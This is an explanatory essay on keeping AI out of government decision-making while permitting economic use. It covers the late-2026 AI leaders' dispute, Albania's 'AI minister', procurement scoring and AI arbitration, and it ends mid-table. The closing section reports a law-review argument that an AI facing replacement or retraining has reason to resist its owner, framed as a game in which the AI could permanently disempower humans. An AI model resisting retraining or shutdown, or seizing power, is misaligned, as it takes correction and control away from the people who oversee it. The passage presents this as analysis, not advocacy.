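# Keeping AI out of government power while allowing it in the economy

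## The proposal and the dispute over it

Supporters of keeping AI out of government power would never let an AI system serve as a legislator, a judge, a minister or any other official with power over people, even if it did the job better than every human candidate. They would still let businesses use AI to write software, design drugs, drive trucks or manage staff. The idea of barring AI from government power goes back at least to the 1970s. The heads of the largest AI companies began to argue about it openly in November 2026, when many insiders had come to think that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person at nearly all intellectual work, was close.

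### What Axios reported and how Amodei replied

Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published by the news site Axios on 25 November, that a common view inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Unnamed sources familiar with internal discussions told Mills that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will hand authority to such systems, and in many cases should, instead of fighting to keep it. Mills gives no number, so "some employees" could mean half the company or a small group. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has often argued in public for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. An Axios spokesperson told Castro (2026), in *Anthropic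 CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, that Axios stands by the story.

The reported consensus combines a forecast that humans will hand power to AI with a recommendation that they should, but people can accept the forecast without the recommendation. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a big AI lab who said that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome" but the only option left once superintelligence exists. Dean Ball is the OpenAI executive whose Harvard lecture became the essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026). *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), in The Harvard Crimson, reports him likewise saying that the industry agrees on a handover because people think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. It is unclear how many people want a handover. Williams (2026),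 in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports one, but Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before writing.

Amodei answered on X the same day that handing governance to AI is "a terrible idea", and that no gain in efficiency or security is worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). He took his reason from the old debate about dictators. Even if an autocrat could decide faster than a parliament, that would not justify giving up self-government, and Amodei holds that the same is true of government by AI (Open Magazine, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance*). His objection therefore applies even if AI governs well, as any case for a permanent prohibition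 must.

He then distinguished governing from completing a specific task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He called his view on these tasks "mixed". He thinks more automation will save many lives, but that some deployments may have to slow down or stop so that people can adjust to losing jobs. He also thinks society may want to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. And people may want to do certain things themselves even where AI does them better, according to an account of the post on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *谁说人类该向AI交权？* (2026).

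The distinction reflects a real difference, but "specific task" describes it poorly. An assessor who sets a tax bill and a judge who refuses bail each complete a specific task from start to finish. Unlike a driver, they make decisions that bind other people with the force of the state. That difference doesn't depend on how large the task is or how much of it a machine performs.

### Amodei's earlier remarks

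Mills collected other remarks Amodei has made over the years. In February 2026, Amodei told The New York Times that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The same month, he told CBS that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. In November 2024, he predicted that AI systems would come to lead scientific research and give orders to the humans in the laboratory. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But Mills also quotes Amodei as saying that in many cases "we do want to stay in charge", even if that leads to worse decisions. The news agency AFP noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Amodei's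 post did not address the earlier remarks.

Some of these remarks fit his distinction easily. A car that brakes by itself exercises no state power, and neither does an AI that directs experiments. The weapons remark fits badly, because killing on a state's behalf is one of the clearest uses of state force. The economy in the 2024 essay is also hard to fit, because a system that sets everyone's income does much of what legislatures now do through taxes and benefits, even if no one calls it a government. Amodei offered this economy as a possibility, not a plan. Readers who know his record well disagree about how to interpret it. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the November post consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. He calls the Axios framing uncharitable because AI already gets some decision-making power every time a programmer lets Claude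 write code. Williams does not believe the denial, and relies mainly on more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic.

### Altman, Wang and the charge of sloganeering

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had used almost the same words a week before Amodei. At The New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November, he called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", Castro reports. Сизов (2026), in a longer Ukrainian account titled *Сем Альтман застерігає від майбутнього, де штучний інтелект, а не люди, керуватиме*, reports that Altman added that people in Silicon Valley increasingly say a handover either will happen or ought to. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who shared the stage, differed only over how to keep people in control. Earlier in the month, Altman had said that if curing cancer means people lose all agency and voice in the future, that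 is "a terrible sales pitch". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to Mills, the critics had not named Anthropic, though their remarks criticized what some see as Amodei's worldview.

Amodei responded with criticism of his own, also without naming anyone. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as writing that some AI chief executives repeat slogans, such as "human control and agency", "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei about the slogans. In a fuller version of the argument, published in translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), Amodei says that every company is releasing models that automate more and more work while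 claiming to understand the risks and guard against them.

This is a fair description of the products, and it applies to Anthropic too. According to the company's share filing, Claude made over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. But the description doesn't show whether the rivals mean what they say about government, because a company that wants AI in every office and in no courtroom would sell the same automation tools as one that wants AI everywhere. Any difference between them would be in what they sell to courts and ministries, and on what terms.

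### The proposal stated exactly

What Amodei, Altman and Wang offered in November was a set of attitudes. As a rule, the idea needs a sharper form:

> No AI system may hold a governance role, however well it would perform. People and firms may use AI for any economic purpose that the general law allows.

A *governance role* is a position whose holder can make decisions that bind others with the force of the state. *Economic use* means using AI to produce, trade or manage in markets and firms, without state authority over others. The first half of the sentence prohibits AI from holding governance roles, and the second permits its economic use. The words "however well it would perform" make the prohibition a *hard boundary*, or bright line, which is a rule that bars AI from a class of roles regardless of performance. Whether such a fixed rule is better than flexible judgment is a separate dispute.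 The words "general law" mean that the proposal leaves existing legal duties unchanged. A bank that lends by algorithm must still obey the law on discrimination, and a carmaker must still meet safety standards.

Someone can accept one half of the proposal and reject the other. Amodei comes close to accepting both halves, but he would qualify the permission for AI in the economy, given what he says about jobs and recursive self-improvement. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Lovely (2026) rejects that permission, arguing that no public ever voted to build machines that replace its labour and that a legitimate democratic process would start with the question of whether to build them at all.

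That objection belongs with a different policy, a general pause on AI, which would stop or slow the building of more capable systems whatever their purpose. Milder policies would cap capability, such as the agreed limits on superintelligence that OpenAI's leaders proposed on 30 November, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The boundary would let a laboratory train a superintelligence and a firm put it in charge of a thousand factories, as long as nobody gave it government power, for example as a judge. Mowshowitz would call this hopeless, because the only plan he knows of that avoids a handover, and isn't at least as bad as one, is not building superintelligent AI. Supporters of the boundary, unlike supporters of a pause, therefore have to believe that people can live alongside very capable AI and still govern themselves.

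AI safety rules also differ from the proposal in that they set conditions. A regulator might require a model to pass certain tests before release, and a model that passes can be sold. Under the proposal, no test result would ever qualify an AI system to serve as a judge. Conversely, a model that helps criminals write malicious software may break several safety rules, but it does not cross the proposal's boundary because it holds no government office.

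The proposal would prohibit government use of AI only where the system itself would hold the power to decide. A tax office could still use AI to translate letters, forecast revenue, search for fraud and draft replies, and a court could use it to find precedents.

### Weizenbaum, the Pope and other outsiders

The best-known precursor of the prohibition is *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the 1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences into questions. He was dismayed that some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automatic therapy. In the book he responded to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, who had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer and had answered "nothing". Weizenbaum found the question itself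 obscene. He argued that even if a computer could reach a judge's decisions, it would not follow that people should let it.

Weizenbaum makes two arguments in the book, and only the second supports a hard boundary. The first is that nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, so nobody should yet give them tasks that demand wisdom. This argument would no longer apply if somebody built a wise machine. The second is that some work calls for respect and understanding between human beings, and a computer should not do that work however able it becomes. Weizenbaum also drew his line in a different place from the one under dispute in 2026. He opposed the use of computers as psychotherapists, the case that prompted him to write, while the proposal would allow it because psychotherapy is often a private business.

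On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, and that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). Legal personhood, which companies have, is the status of being able to hold rights and duties in law, such as owning property or being sued. Courts, police and armies make many of the decisions the Pope listed. But requiring human oversight may be less strict than the proposal, because an AI could still serve as a magistrate while a senior judge watched its work and stepped in when something went wrong.

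Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible Democratic candidate for president in 2028, also made a religious argument the week of the Axios story. Citing the Book of Genesis, he told an Axios interviewer that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Taken literally, this would rule out an AI chief executive as well as an AI governor. Moore and the Pope both support keeping AI out of government power, but neither endorsed allowing it in the economy in these remarks.

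### Terms for describing who decides

Much of the argument depends on small differences in how an office uses AI. Suppose a woman applies for a disability benefit. Whoever can grant or refuse it has *decision authority*, the power to make a choice that takes effect without anyone else having to make it. If an AI system summarises her medical file and suggests a refusal, but an official makes up their own mind, the agency is making *advisory use* of AI, meaning that the system informs, drafts or recommends while a person keeps decision authority. If the refusal goes out without a person considering her individual case, it is a *fully automated decision*.

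An agency can also require *human sign-off*, which means that a person must approve an AI output before it takes effect. This formally leaves the official in charge, but their actual control depends on whether they ever reject an output. *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when other evidence should lead one to reject it, makes rejection less likely. An official with two hundred files to approve in a morning may hold decision authority only in name.

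If the statute grants a fixed sum to everyone with a given diagnosis, the official only checks whether she has it. If it lets the official excuse a late application for good cause, the official has *discretion*, the freedom to choose between several lawful outcomes. The drawbacks of prohibiting AI in governance roles seem much greater in the first kind of case, where a machine would only apply a rule, than in the second.

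Two further terms describe the government behind the decision. *Legitimacy* is a government's right to rule, which an occupying army may lack even if it pays benefits promptly. *Accountability* is a decision-maker's duty to give reasons and face consequences, including removal. A legitimate government can include unaccountable decision-makers, such as a minister in a freely elected government who will not explain a refusal and whom nobody can dismiss for it.

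Finally, *gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces the human work they depended on. It could happen without any law appointing an AI to a position, even in a country where humans hold every public office. In remarks that Castro quotes, the historian Yuval Noah Harari describes something close to it. His biggest fear is that within five, ten or twenty years people will "have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science.

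## What counts as holding a governance role

Few governments would openly appoint a machine to a position with power over people. More often, an agency buys software and gives it part of an official's work while the official keeps the title. A usable definition of a governance role therefore can't depend on who holds the title. Three questions about a system's output are enough to settle most cases.

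One test is whether the output binds people, meaning that it changes someone's rights, duties or legal status unless somebody intervenes. A refused permit binds the applicant, but a state weather forecast doesn't bind anyone, even if many farmers rely on it. An output can also bind indirectly, when the law or an agency's own rules require the next official to follow it.

An official needs more than formal authority to have a realistic chance of overruling a machine. They also need the case file, time to read it, enough knowledge to disagree, and the ability to disagree without ruining their career. How often officials who meet these conditions actually overrule a machine is a separate empirical question.

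One test of whether a machine holds a governance role is whose reasons explain the outcome. Suppose an applicant is refused a pension because the statute sets the pension age at 65 and she is 64. The legislature's reasons explain that refusal, and a machine that compared the two numbers added nothing to them. But if she is refused because a model weighed forty features of her file and produced a low total, no person's reasons explain the refusal, even if ten people approved the purchase of the model.

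An AI system holds decision authority when its output is binding, no person could realistically choose a different outcome, and the reasons for the outcome come from the system. It holds a governance role when it has that authority over a continuing class of matters. In practice, almost every system with decision authority will also hold a governance role, because institutions rarely install software to decide a single case.

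Without the question about reasons, the definition would cover every automatic process in the state, including a computer that pays a fixed child allowance. The computer makes thousands of fully automated decisions, but legislators chose the outcomes in advance for everyone.

| Use of AI | Example | Does it bind? | Could a person choose otherwise? | Whose reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical work | Checking a birth date against the pension age | Yes | Often not | The legislature's |
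| Advice | Suggesting which restaurant to inspect | No | Yes | The inspector's, if they weigh the suggestion |
| Drafting | Writing the conditions of a permit | Only once an official adopts it | Yes, if they read it | Mixed |
| Decision | Refusing a late application for lack of good cause | Yes | No | The system's |
| Office-holding | Deciding all such applications, and what good cause means | Yes | No | The system's, even in cases nobody foresaw |

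Drafting is hard to classify. Each choice of wording settles something, and whoever signs the text adopts all of those choices, including any they didn't notice. An official who reads a ten-page draft and rewrites two pages has made it their own, but that is hard to say of one who signs six hundred pages after reading only the summary.

### Ford's mechanism and policy

*AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy*, a conference address by the computer scientist Bryan Ford (2020), proposes a simpler line based on the software design principle of separating mechanism from policy. Mechanism is a set of tools that work the same way whatever people use them for, and policy settles what people should use them for. Ford would let AI detect a car at an intersection and measure its speed, but not decide whether its driver looks suspicious enough for the highway patrol to stop. He would also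 let it label the houses and roads in an aerial photograph, but not choose or even suggest which neighbourhoods the police should watch more closely.

Ford gives four reasons. Trained models are opaque, while the rule of law requires rules that the governed can read and contest. They absorb biases from their training data, in more ways than anyone can check for. They use past behaviour as the standard for the future. And letting them make policy means accepting a guardian, a supposedly wiser ruler who does not answer to the governed, which Ford rejects whether the guardian is a person or a machine. The first three objections fit the software he had in mind in 2020, which learned to reproduce decisions from a dataset, better than they fit a system that can read a new statute and argue from its text. A hard boundary needs an objection that would hold however much the technology improved, and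 only the objection to guardians would.

Ford's ban is also much wider than the proposal's, which allows AI to advise. He rejects AI recommendations on policy as firmly as AI decisions, because he expects officials to accept the recommendations out of laziness and blame the machine for mistakes. He would make AI influence on policy as illegal as foreign influence. A government enforcing his ban would have to stop its officials from asking a chatbot for an opinion on policy.

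The distinction between setting a policy and carrying it out is hard to apply when carrying out the policy settles what it is. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to estimate each claim's probability of fraud, *p*, and freezes payment above some threshold. Estimating *p* looks purely mechanical, but choosing the threshold requires a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *h* be the harm of freezing an honest claim and *f* the harm of paying a fraudulent one. Freezing does less expected harm than paying when (1 − *p*)*h* < *pf*, or *p* > *h*/(*h* + *f*). If the agency considers the two harms equal, it should freeze claims above 0.5. If it considers freezing an honest claim four times as bad as paying a fraudulent one, the threshold rises to 0.8.

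No dataset contains *h* or *f*. Suppose that lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 adds 1,000 freezes, 650 on fraudsters and 350 on honest claimants. Whether to accept that trade-off is as political a decision as most of what parliaments vote on, yet a vendor can make it for the agency by choosing the software's default threshold. If the software tunes its own threshold to maximise the money saved, it in effect sets *h* to zero.

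Ministers can fix part of this problem by setting and publishing the threshold themselves, but automatic freezing would still be an exercise of authority by the model, because the model supplies the reason for it. A speed camera checks whether a driver broke a limit that people wrote into law. No law says that people who resemble past fraudsters lose their payments, so when the model freezes a claim because of that resemblance, the reason comes from the model. If a high score only sent the file to an investigator, who had to find proof before stopping any money, the agency would be using the model for advice, which Ford would still forbid.

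### Albania's "AI minister"

Albania seems at first sight to have done what the proposal forbids. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as a member of his new government. He promised that it would make all decisions on public tenders and make them "100-percent corruption-free" (Dawn, 2025). Until then Diella had been an assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal, where it had helped to issue 36,600 documents, according to official figures. The National Agency for Information Society, a state body, had built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026).

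The legal texts gave Diella a much smaller role than Rama's speech did. President Bajram Begaj's decree of 12 September 2025 appointed only Rama. Article 2 gave him "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence 'Diella'", in the translation given by Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. Other translations, such as the one in the Manila Bulletin (2025), have "Virtual Minister" instead of "Ministry". In both versions, the clause makes Rama responsible without giving the software any power. Three days later Begaj appointed sixteen ministers, and Diella was not among them. The Albanian Government's published cabinet list mentions Diella only in Rama's entry, as one of his responsibilities.

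Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the Diella clauses in both decrees. A majority of the judges dismissed the request on 8 October 2026. Their announcement, which Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints in full, begins with the principle that the use of a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. The judges then found that they had no jurisdiction on any of the three grounds they considered. First, the challenged wording affected only Rama and laid down no general rule. Second, the members of parliament were not themselves party to a conflict between branches of the state. Third, there was no actual constitutional official whose appointment the court could review, so the dismissal did not amount to approval of an AI minister.

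The full reasoning followed on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the majority described Diella as a program without legal capacity and a tool for processing procurement data, and said the rules on who may be a minister do not apply to it. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the clauses as unconstitutional.

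The majority's point about legal capacity would make a bad definition for the proposal, though it may be good law. Software lacks legal capacity whatever it does, so under that definition even a system that picked the winner of every tender in Albania would not be an official, and nobody could ever break a ban on AI officials. The principle that technology cannot transfer or replace public powers is more useful, because a court could apply it to what a system does.

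Diella's work in procurement looks modest. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated notice from the government's Media and Information Agency, reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aims to bring AI into public procurement by the autumn of the following year. In October 2026, according to the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026), Ibrahimaj promised a start that same autumn. The dates conflict, but she would be unlikely to promise a start if AI had already been running in procurement for a year. In November, Rama presented a new centralised purchasing system in which AI will analyse risk, according to Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026). He also announced a second assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella.

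On this evidence, Diella has held a title but no governance role. That could change, since Rama's stated aim is to run procurement entirely through AI (24 Orë, *Rama*, 2026). A system that actually made all the decisions on tenders would hold a governance role even if the decree didn't change.

In February 2026 Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella's avatar uses, sued the government, the agency and Rama. Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports her claim that her contract covered only the e-Albania assistant, not a political role. The government called the suit unfounded, and the case was still in court around the start of June. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI*, citing the Austrian newspaper Der Standard, reports that anti-corruption prosecutors had the agency's director and her deputy placed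 under house arrest on suspicion of steering tenders to friendly companies. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the investigation was still open in September.

Neither report alleges that the software rigged anything. But the investigation is relevant to Rama's argument that AI would reduce corruption by limiting human discretion, because the people who build and configure a tender system can also favour a bidder, and can do so in every later tender by changing the settings once.

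### A cabinet adviser, a candidate and a rule-writer

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. An adviser without a vote cannot make binding decisions, so on the announced terms the system holds no governance role. Calling it a "member" does not change that, just as calling an AI system a "minister" did not in Albania. Its actual influence is harder to judge, because an outsider would need to know how often ministers went against its analysis, and cabinets deliberate in secret.

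Victor Miller's 2024 campaign for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, is a harder case. He promised that a chatbot he called VIC, built on OpenAI's ChatGPT, would make the decisions, while he attended the meetings and signed the papers. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a person can run for office. Local officials left Miller on the ballot because the candidate listed on it was a person. OpenAI shut off his access because he had broken its rules on political campaigning, and he lost the August primary with 327 votes.

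If Miller had won and kept his promise, two of the three questions would have had conflicting answers. The chatbot, VIC, would have supplied the reasons for every decision, but Miller could have overruled it at any time. The better conclusion is that VIC would have held the office, because a veto Miller had promised never to use would not have protected a shopkeeper whose licence the chatbot refused, and no person would have considered the shopkeeper's case. But this conclusion depends on Miller's unusual candour, since a mayor who quietly asked a chatbot about everything and nearly always agreed with it would look like any other mayor from outside.

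Steve Endacott stood for the British parliament as "AI Steve" in July 2024 and won 179 votes. His chatbot would have collected ideas from local people, and a panel of residents would have told him how to vote. The reasons for his decisions would have come from the residents, with the software only gathering and passing on their ideas.

In the United States, AI has come closer to legal power through drafting regulations. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini model and had already used it on an unpublished aviation rule. The department's top lawyer reportedly told staff that a "good enough" rule would do. A draft has no legal force, and an agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and give reasons for the final version, so people get several chances to change or reject it. Those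 chances are worth less if staff also use the model to summarise the comments and write the replies. An official could then sign a rule and its justification without any person having contributed reasons at any step.

A tool built by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had a larger role in policy. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the tool sorted through about 200,000 federal rules to propose which to repeal. The model suggested what to decide as well as how to word it, though agency staff were supposed to check its choices. The office no longer existed as a central body by that November.

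### A public tender in five stages

Rama's promise covered "all decisions" on tenders, which include more than the final signature. Suppose a city wants to buy forty school buses.

A city buying buses starts with a *specification*, the list of what the buses must do. An AI system can draft it, and the draft may require a range of 300 kilometres, which happens to rule out the only local manufacturer. If an official asks where that number came from and decides to keep it, the city has used AI only for drafting. If the system publishes the specification itself, it has already exercised authority, because it has decided how to spend public money, even though no bidder has lost anything yet.

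At the *eligibility* stage, the city excludes firms that may not bid. Checking that a bidder has paid its taxes and has the required insurance is clerical work, and software can do it without any authority of its own. Some grounds for exclusion require judgment, such as whether a past dispute with another city amounts to serious misconduct. If the system excludes a firm on such a ground, it has decided that firm's case.

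Authority is easiest to miss in *scoring*. Suppose the tender gives up to 60 points for price and 40 for quality. A bidder's price points are the lowest price divided by its own price, times 60. Firm A bids €10 million and gets 60 points, and Firm B bids €11 million and gets 54.5. This step takes only arithmetic. A language model then reads the two proposals and gives A 28 points for quality and B 34. B wins by 88.5 to 88, but would have lost if the model had given it one point less.

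There may be nothing left to decide at the *award* stage. If the rules require the city to choose the proposal with the highest total, the official's signature is clerical, and the only real choice was the model's quality score. A law that reserved the award for a human would achieve nothing here, because the city would already comply with it. The model's scores would be advice if the official could reread the proposals, change the quality scores and explain the change, and had the time and knowledge to do so.

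The *appeal* is the last chance for a person to take the decision back from the model. If Firm A complains and a panel of people rescores both proposals, the panel decides, at least for firms that can afford to complain. If the panel checks only that the city followed its own procedure, the model's 34 points stand. If another AI system hears the appeal and nobody can review its ruling, that system holds a governance role under any definition.

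The risk analysis that Rama announced in November 2026 could amount to either advice or a decision, depending on what its alerts do. The system is advising if an alert sends a bid to an auditor who decides what to do about it. But if an alert removes the bidder from the tender, the system has made the decision long before anyone is due to sign.

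## What counts as economic use

The proposal would restrict the AI a city uses to score tenders but not the AI a bank uses to assess loans, even when the bank's decision could do more harm. Firm A lost one sale when it missed the school-bus tender by half a point. If its bank then ran the firm's accounts through a credit model and called in its loan, the company might have to close.

Private companies make many decisions with this much power over people. A landlord's screening software can keep a family out of a flat, and a hiring model can reject an applicant before anyone reads her cover letter. A social network can delete the account a plumber uses to find most of his customers.

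The state also enforces many private decisions. For example, a bailiff will eventually remove a tenant who stays after the lease ends. This does not give the landlord a governance role, because the tenant agreed to a lease with an end date. A tax office, by contrast, can impose a debt on someone who never agreed to anything. Economic use therefore covers AI that makes, refuses or manages agreements, under laws that people wrote. This distinction is harder to apply when people have very little choice about an agreement.

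### Ownership, exit and function

The simplest test is ownership, which counts AI as government use if the state owns or runs it and as economic use otherwise. Anyone can apply this test by looking up who holds the shares. But it would count a robot cook in a ministry canteen as government use, and it would let a ministry escape the prohibition by outsourcing the work to a private company.

Under an exit test, a use of AI would count as economic only if the people it affects can leave without undue hardship. Stanger (2026) argues in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* that a person who can leave an AI provider is a citizen and a person who cannot is "a subject".

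Exit requires access to a different decision-maker, not just a different company, so counting companies can overstate how much exit people have. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse one sound borrower in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will refuse only one sound borrower in 100,000. If all five buy the same model, they will all refuse the same one in ten, and those borrowers gain nothing by trying another of the five.

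The third option is to look at the function and ignore who performs it. But countries disagree about which functions are public. Some run their own railways and electricity companies, while others leave both to the market. A narrower definition, which avoids most of that dispute, treats a function as public if it includes the power to impose duties or penalties on people without their agreement, or to decide who gets public money. Under this definition, running trains is economic even when the state does it, but a private rail company that fines passengers under a criminal statute is performing a governmental function.

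| Use of AI | By ownership | By exit | By function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting awards for a private arbitration body | Economic | Economic, while both sides can refuse | Economic, if the dispute is private |
| Deciding welfare claims under a state contract | Economic | Governmental | Governmental |
| Voting on the board of a state investment fund | Governmental | Economic for most people | Mixed |
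| Cutting shops off from a private payment network | Economic | Governmental, if shops have no alternative | Economic |

### An AI that drafts arbitration awards

Arbitration is a private substitute for a lawsuit, in which two sides agree to accept the ruling of someone other than a judge. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both sides consent to have an AI system "make a preliminary decision". The system summarises their claims and evidence, and each side can comment on the summaries. It picks the human arbitrator from the association's roster, then drafts an award with brief reasons and any damages. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing. Courts can enter judgment on the signed award, so a loser who refuses to pay faces the same enforcement as someone who lost in court.

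The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the system as mainly a tool for analysis and summary, which is milder than "preliminary decision". Which description fits better depends on how often arbitrators change the draft. The parties cannot find out, because they never see the draft award or the AI's analysis of the key issues, and the rules bar them from calling the arbitrator to testify later. The arbitrator's schedule is also tight, with the award normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. The $2,500 filing cost has to cover both the association's fees and the arbitrator's pay.

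On paper, then, a person keeps decision authority. But even if every arbitrator signed every draft unread, this would still be economic use, because nobody has to take part. The service handles two-party construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone. A respondent who declines goes to ordinary arbitration, even if the original contract named the American Arbitration Association. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published by the association, mentions plans to expand to other kinds of case. If phone companies or employers could write the AI into standard contracts and hold people to it, the right to refuse would protect them much less.

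In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award because an AI tool had invented every legal citation in it, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) quotes the court's finding that the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power". The court left arbitrators free to use AI for help.

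One side in that case was a public health body, and the dispute arose under an agreement on what that body pays the providers of certain services, as the law firm Gowling WLG explains. The health body had agreed to arbitration, but the money was public. An AI that settled such disputes alone would be deciding how to spend public funds, so the prohibition should cover it, although the same software could settle a dispute between two private builders.

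### A welfare contractor and a payment network

Suppose a state pays a company to run its disability benefit. The company's AI reads a claimant's medical file, judges that she could work, and sends a refusal on the state's letterhead. The AI holds a governance role here, just as it would inside the ministry, because the claimant has no other benefits office to try and the refusal takes effect only through a statute that gives someone the power to refuse. A test based on ownership would instead count this as economic use, since the company owns the software and employs everyone involved.

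The company could still use AI for clerical work and for drafts that a state official properly reviewed, but not to decide claims.

A payment network is harder to classify. Suppose a private network's AI suspects a shop of fraud and cuts it off. The network has only refused to do business with the shop, without imposing a fine. But a shop that cannot take cards may not last long, and it may have just one other network to turn to, so by the exit test this looks like government power.

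Prohibition would be a poor remedy, though. Networks have to approve or block payments within moments, so requiring a person to decide each one would end either fraud control or card payments. Lawmakers could instead require the network to give reasons, let the shop appeal to a person, and keep serving the shop until the appeal is over. The shop's lack of alternatives is a good reason for duties like these, but it doesn't make the network a state. The answer would change if a government ordered the network to cut off anyone its AI judged disloyal, because the AI would then be choosing whom the state punishes.

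So whether AI may hold a role at all should depend on the role's function, and how strictly the law regulates permitted roles should depend on people's ability to exit. Ownership is at most evidence of a role's function.

### A vote on the board of Samruk-Kazyna

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, is partly a business and partly an arm of the state. The government is its only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs its board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced SKAI, a system built on a Kazakh language model, as an independent digital member of the board with voting rights. SKAI analyses regulations, the fund's documents and board decisions going back to 2008. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as one of eight members but counts only four independent directors, all of them people.

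The announcement does not explain how the software casts its vote or what legal weight the vote has. Suppose the vote counts like any other, everyone attends, and motions pass by simple majority. The closest split among the seven people is 4–3, which SKAI's vote would turn into 5–3 or 4–4. SKAI could therefore block a motion that four of the people support, but it could carry one that four oppose only if the chair has a casting vote and uses it in favor. This gives SKAI some power, but far from enough to run the fund. The news agency Fergana asked whether the appointment was a publicity stunt.

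Much of the board's work is ordinary company business, such as approving the budget of Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. But the first meeting that SKAI attended also took up the president's instructions on large infrastructure projects, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*. A board that chooses which region gets a power station is allocating public money, as a ministry would. Supporters of the boundary should therefore let SKAI analyse the fund's papers but take away its vote. They would not object to SKAI holding a voting seat on the board of a private supermarket chain.

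### Contract, property and tort rights for AIs

SKAI votes on what to do with other people's property. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law review article by a law professor and a philosopher, argues that some AI systems should have the right to own property themselves, make contracts and bring tort suits, which are claims for compensation from someone who has harmed them. Companies already have these rights. The article argues that giving them to AIs would make people safer, and its case does not depend on whether AIs can suffer.

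Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems that can plan strategically, have goals somewhat different from ours, and are capable enough to have a chance of escaping human control. Under current law, such a system is property. Its owner would replace a system that shares 40% of the owner's goals with one that shares 80%, so the AI has a reason to resist. If it does, governments will side with the owner. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, and an AI attack means permanently disempowering people. Each cell in the payoff table lists the human payoff first.

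| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
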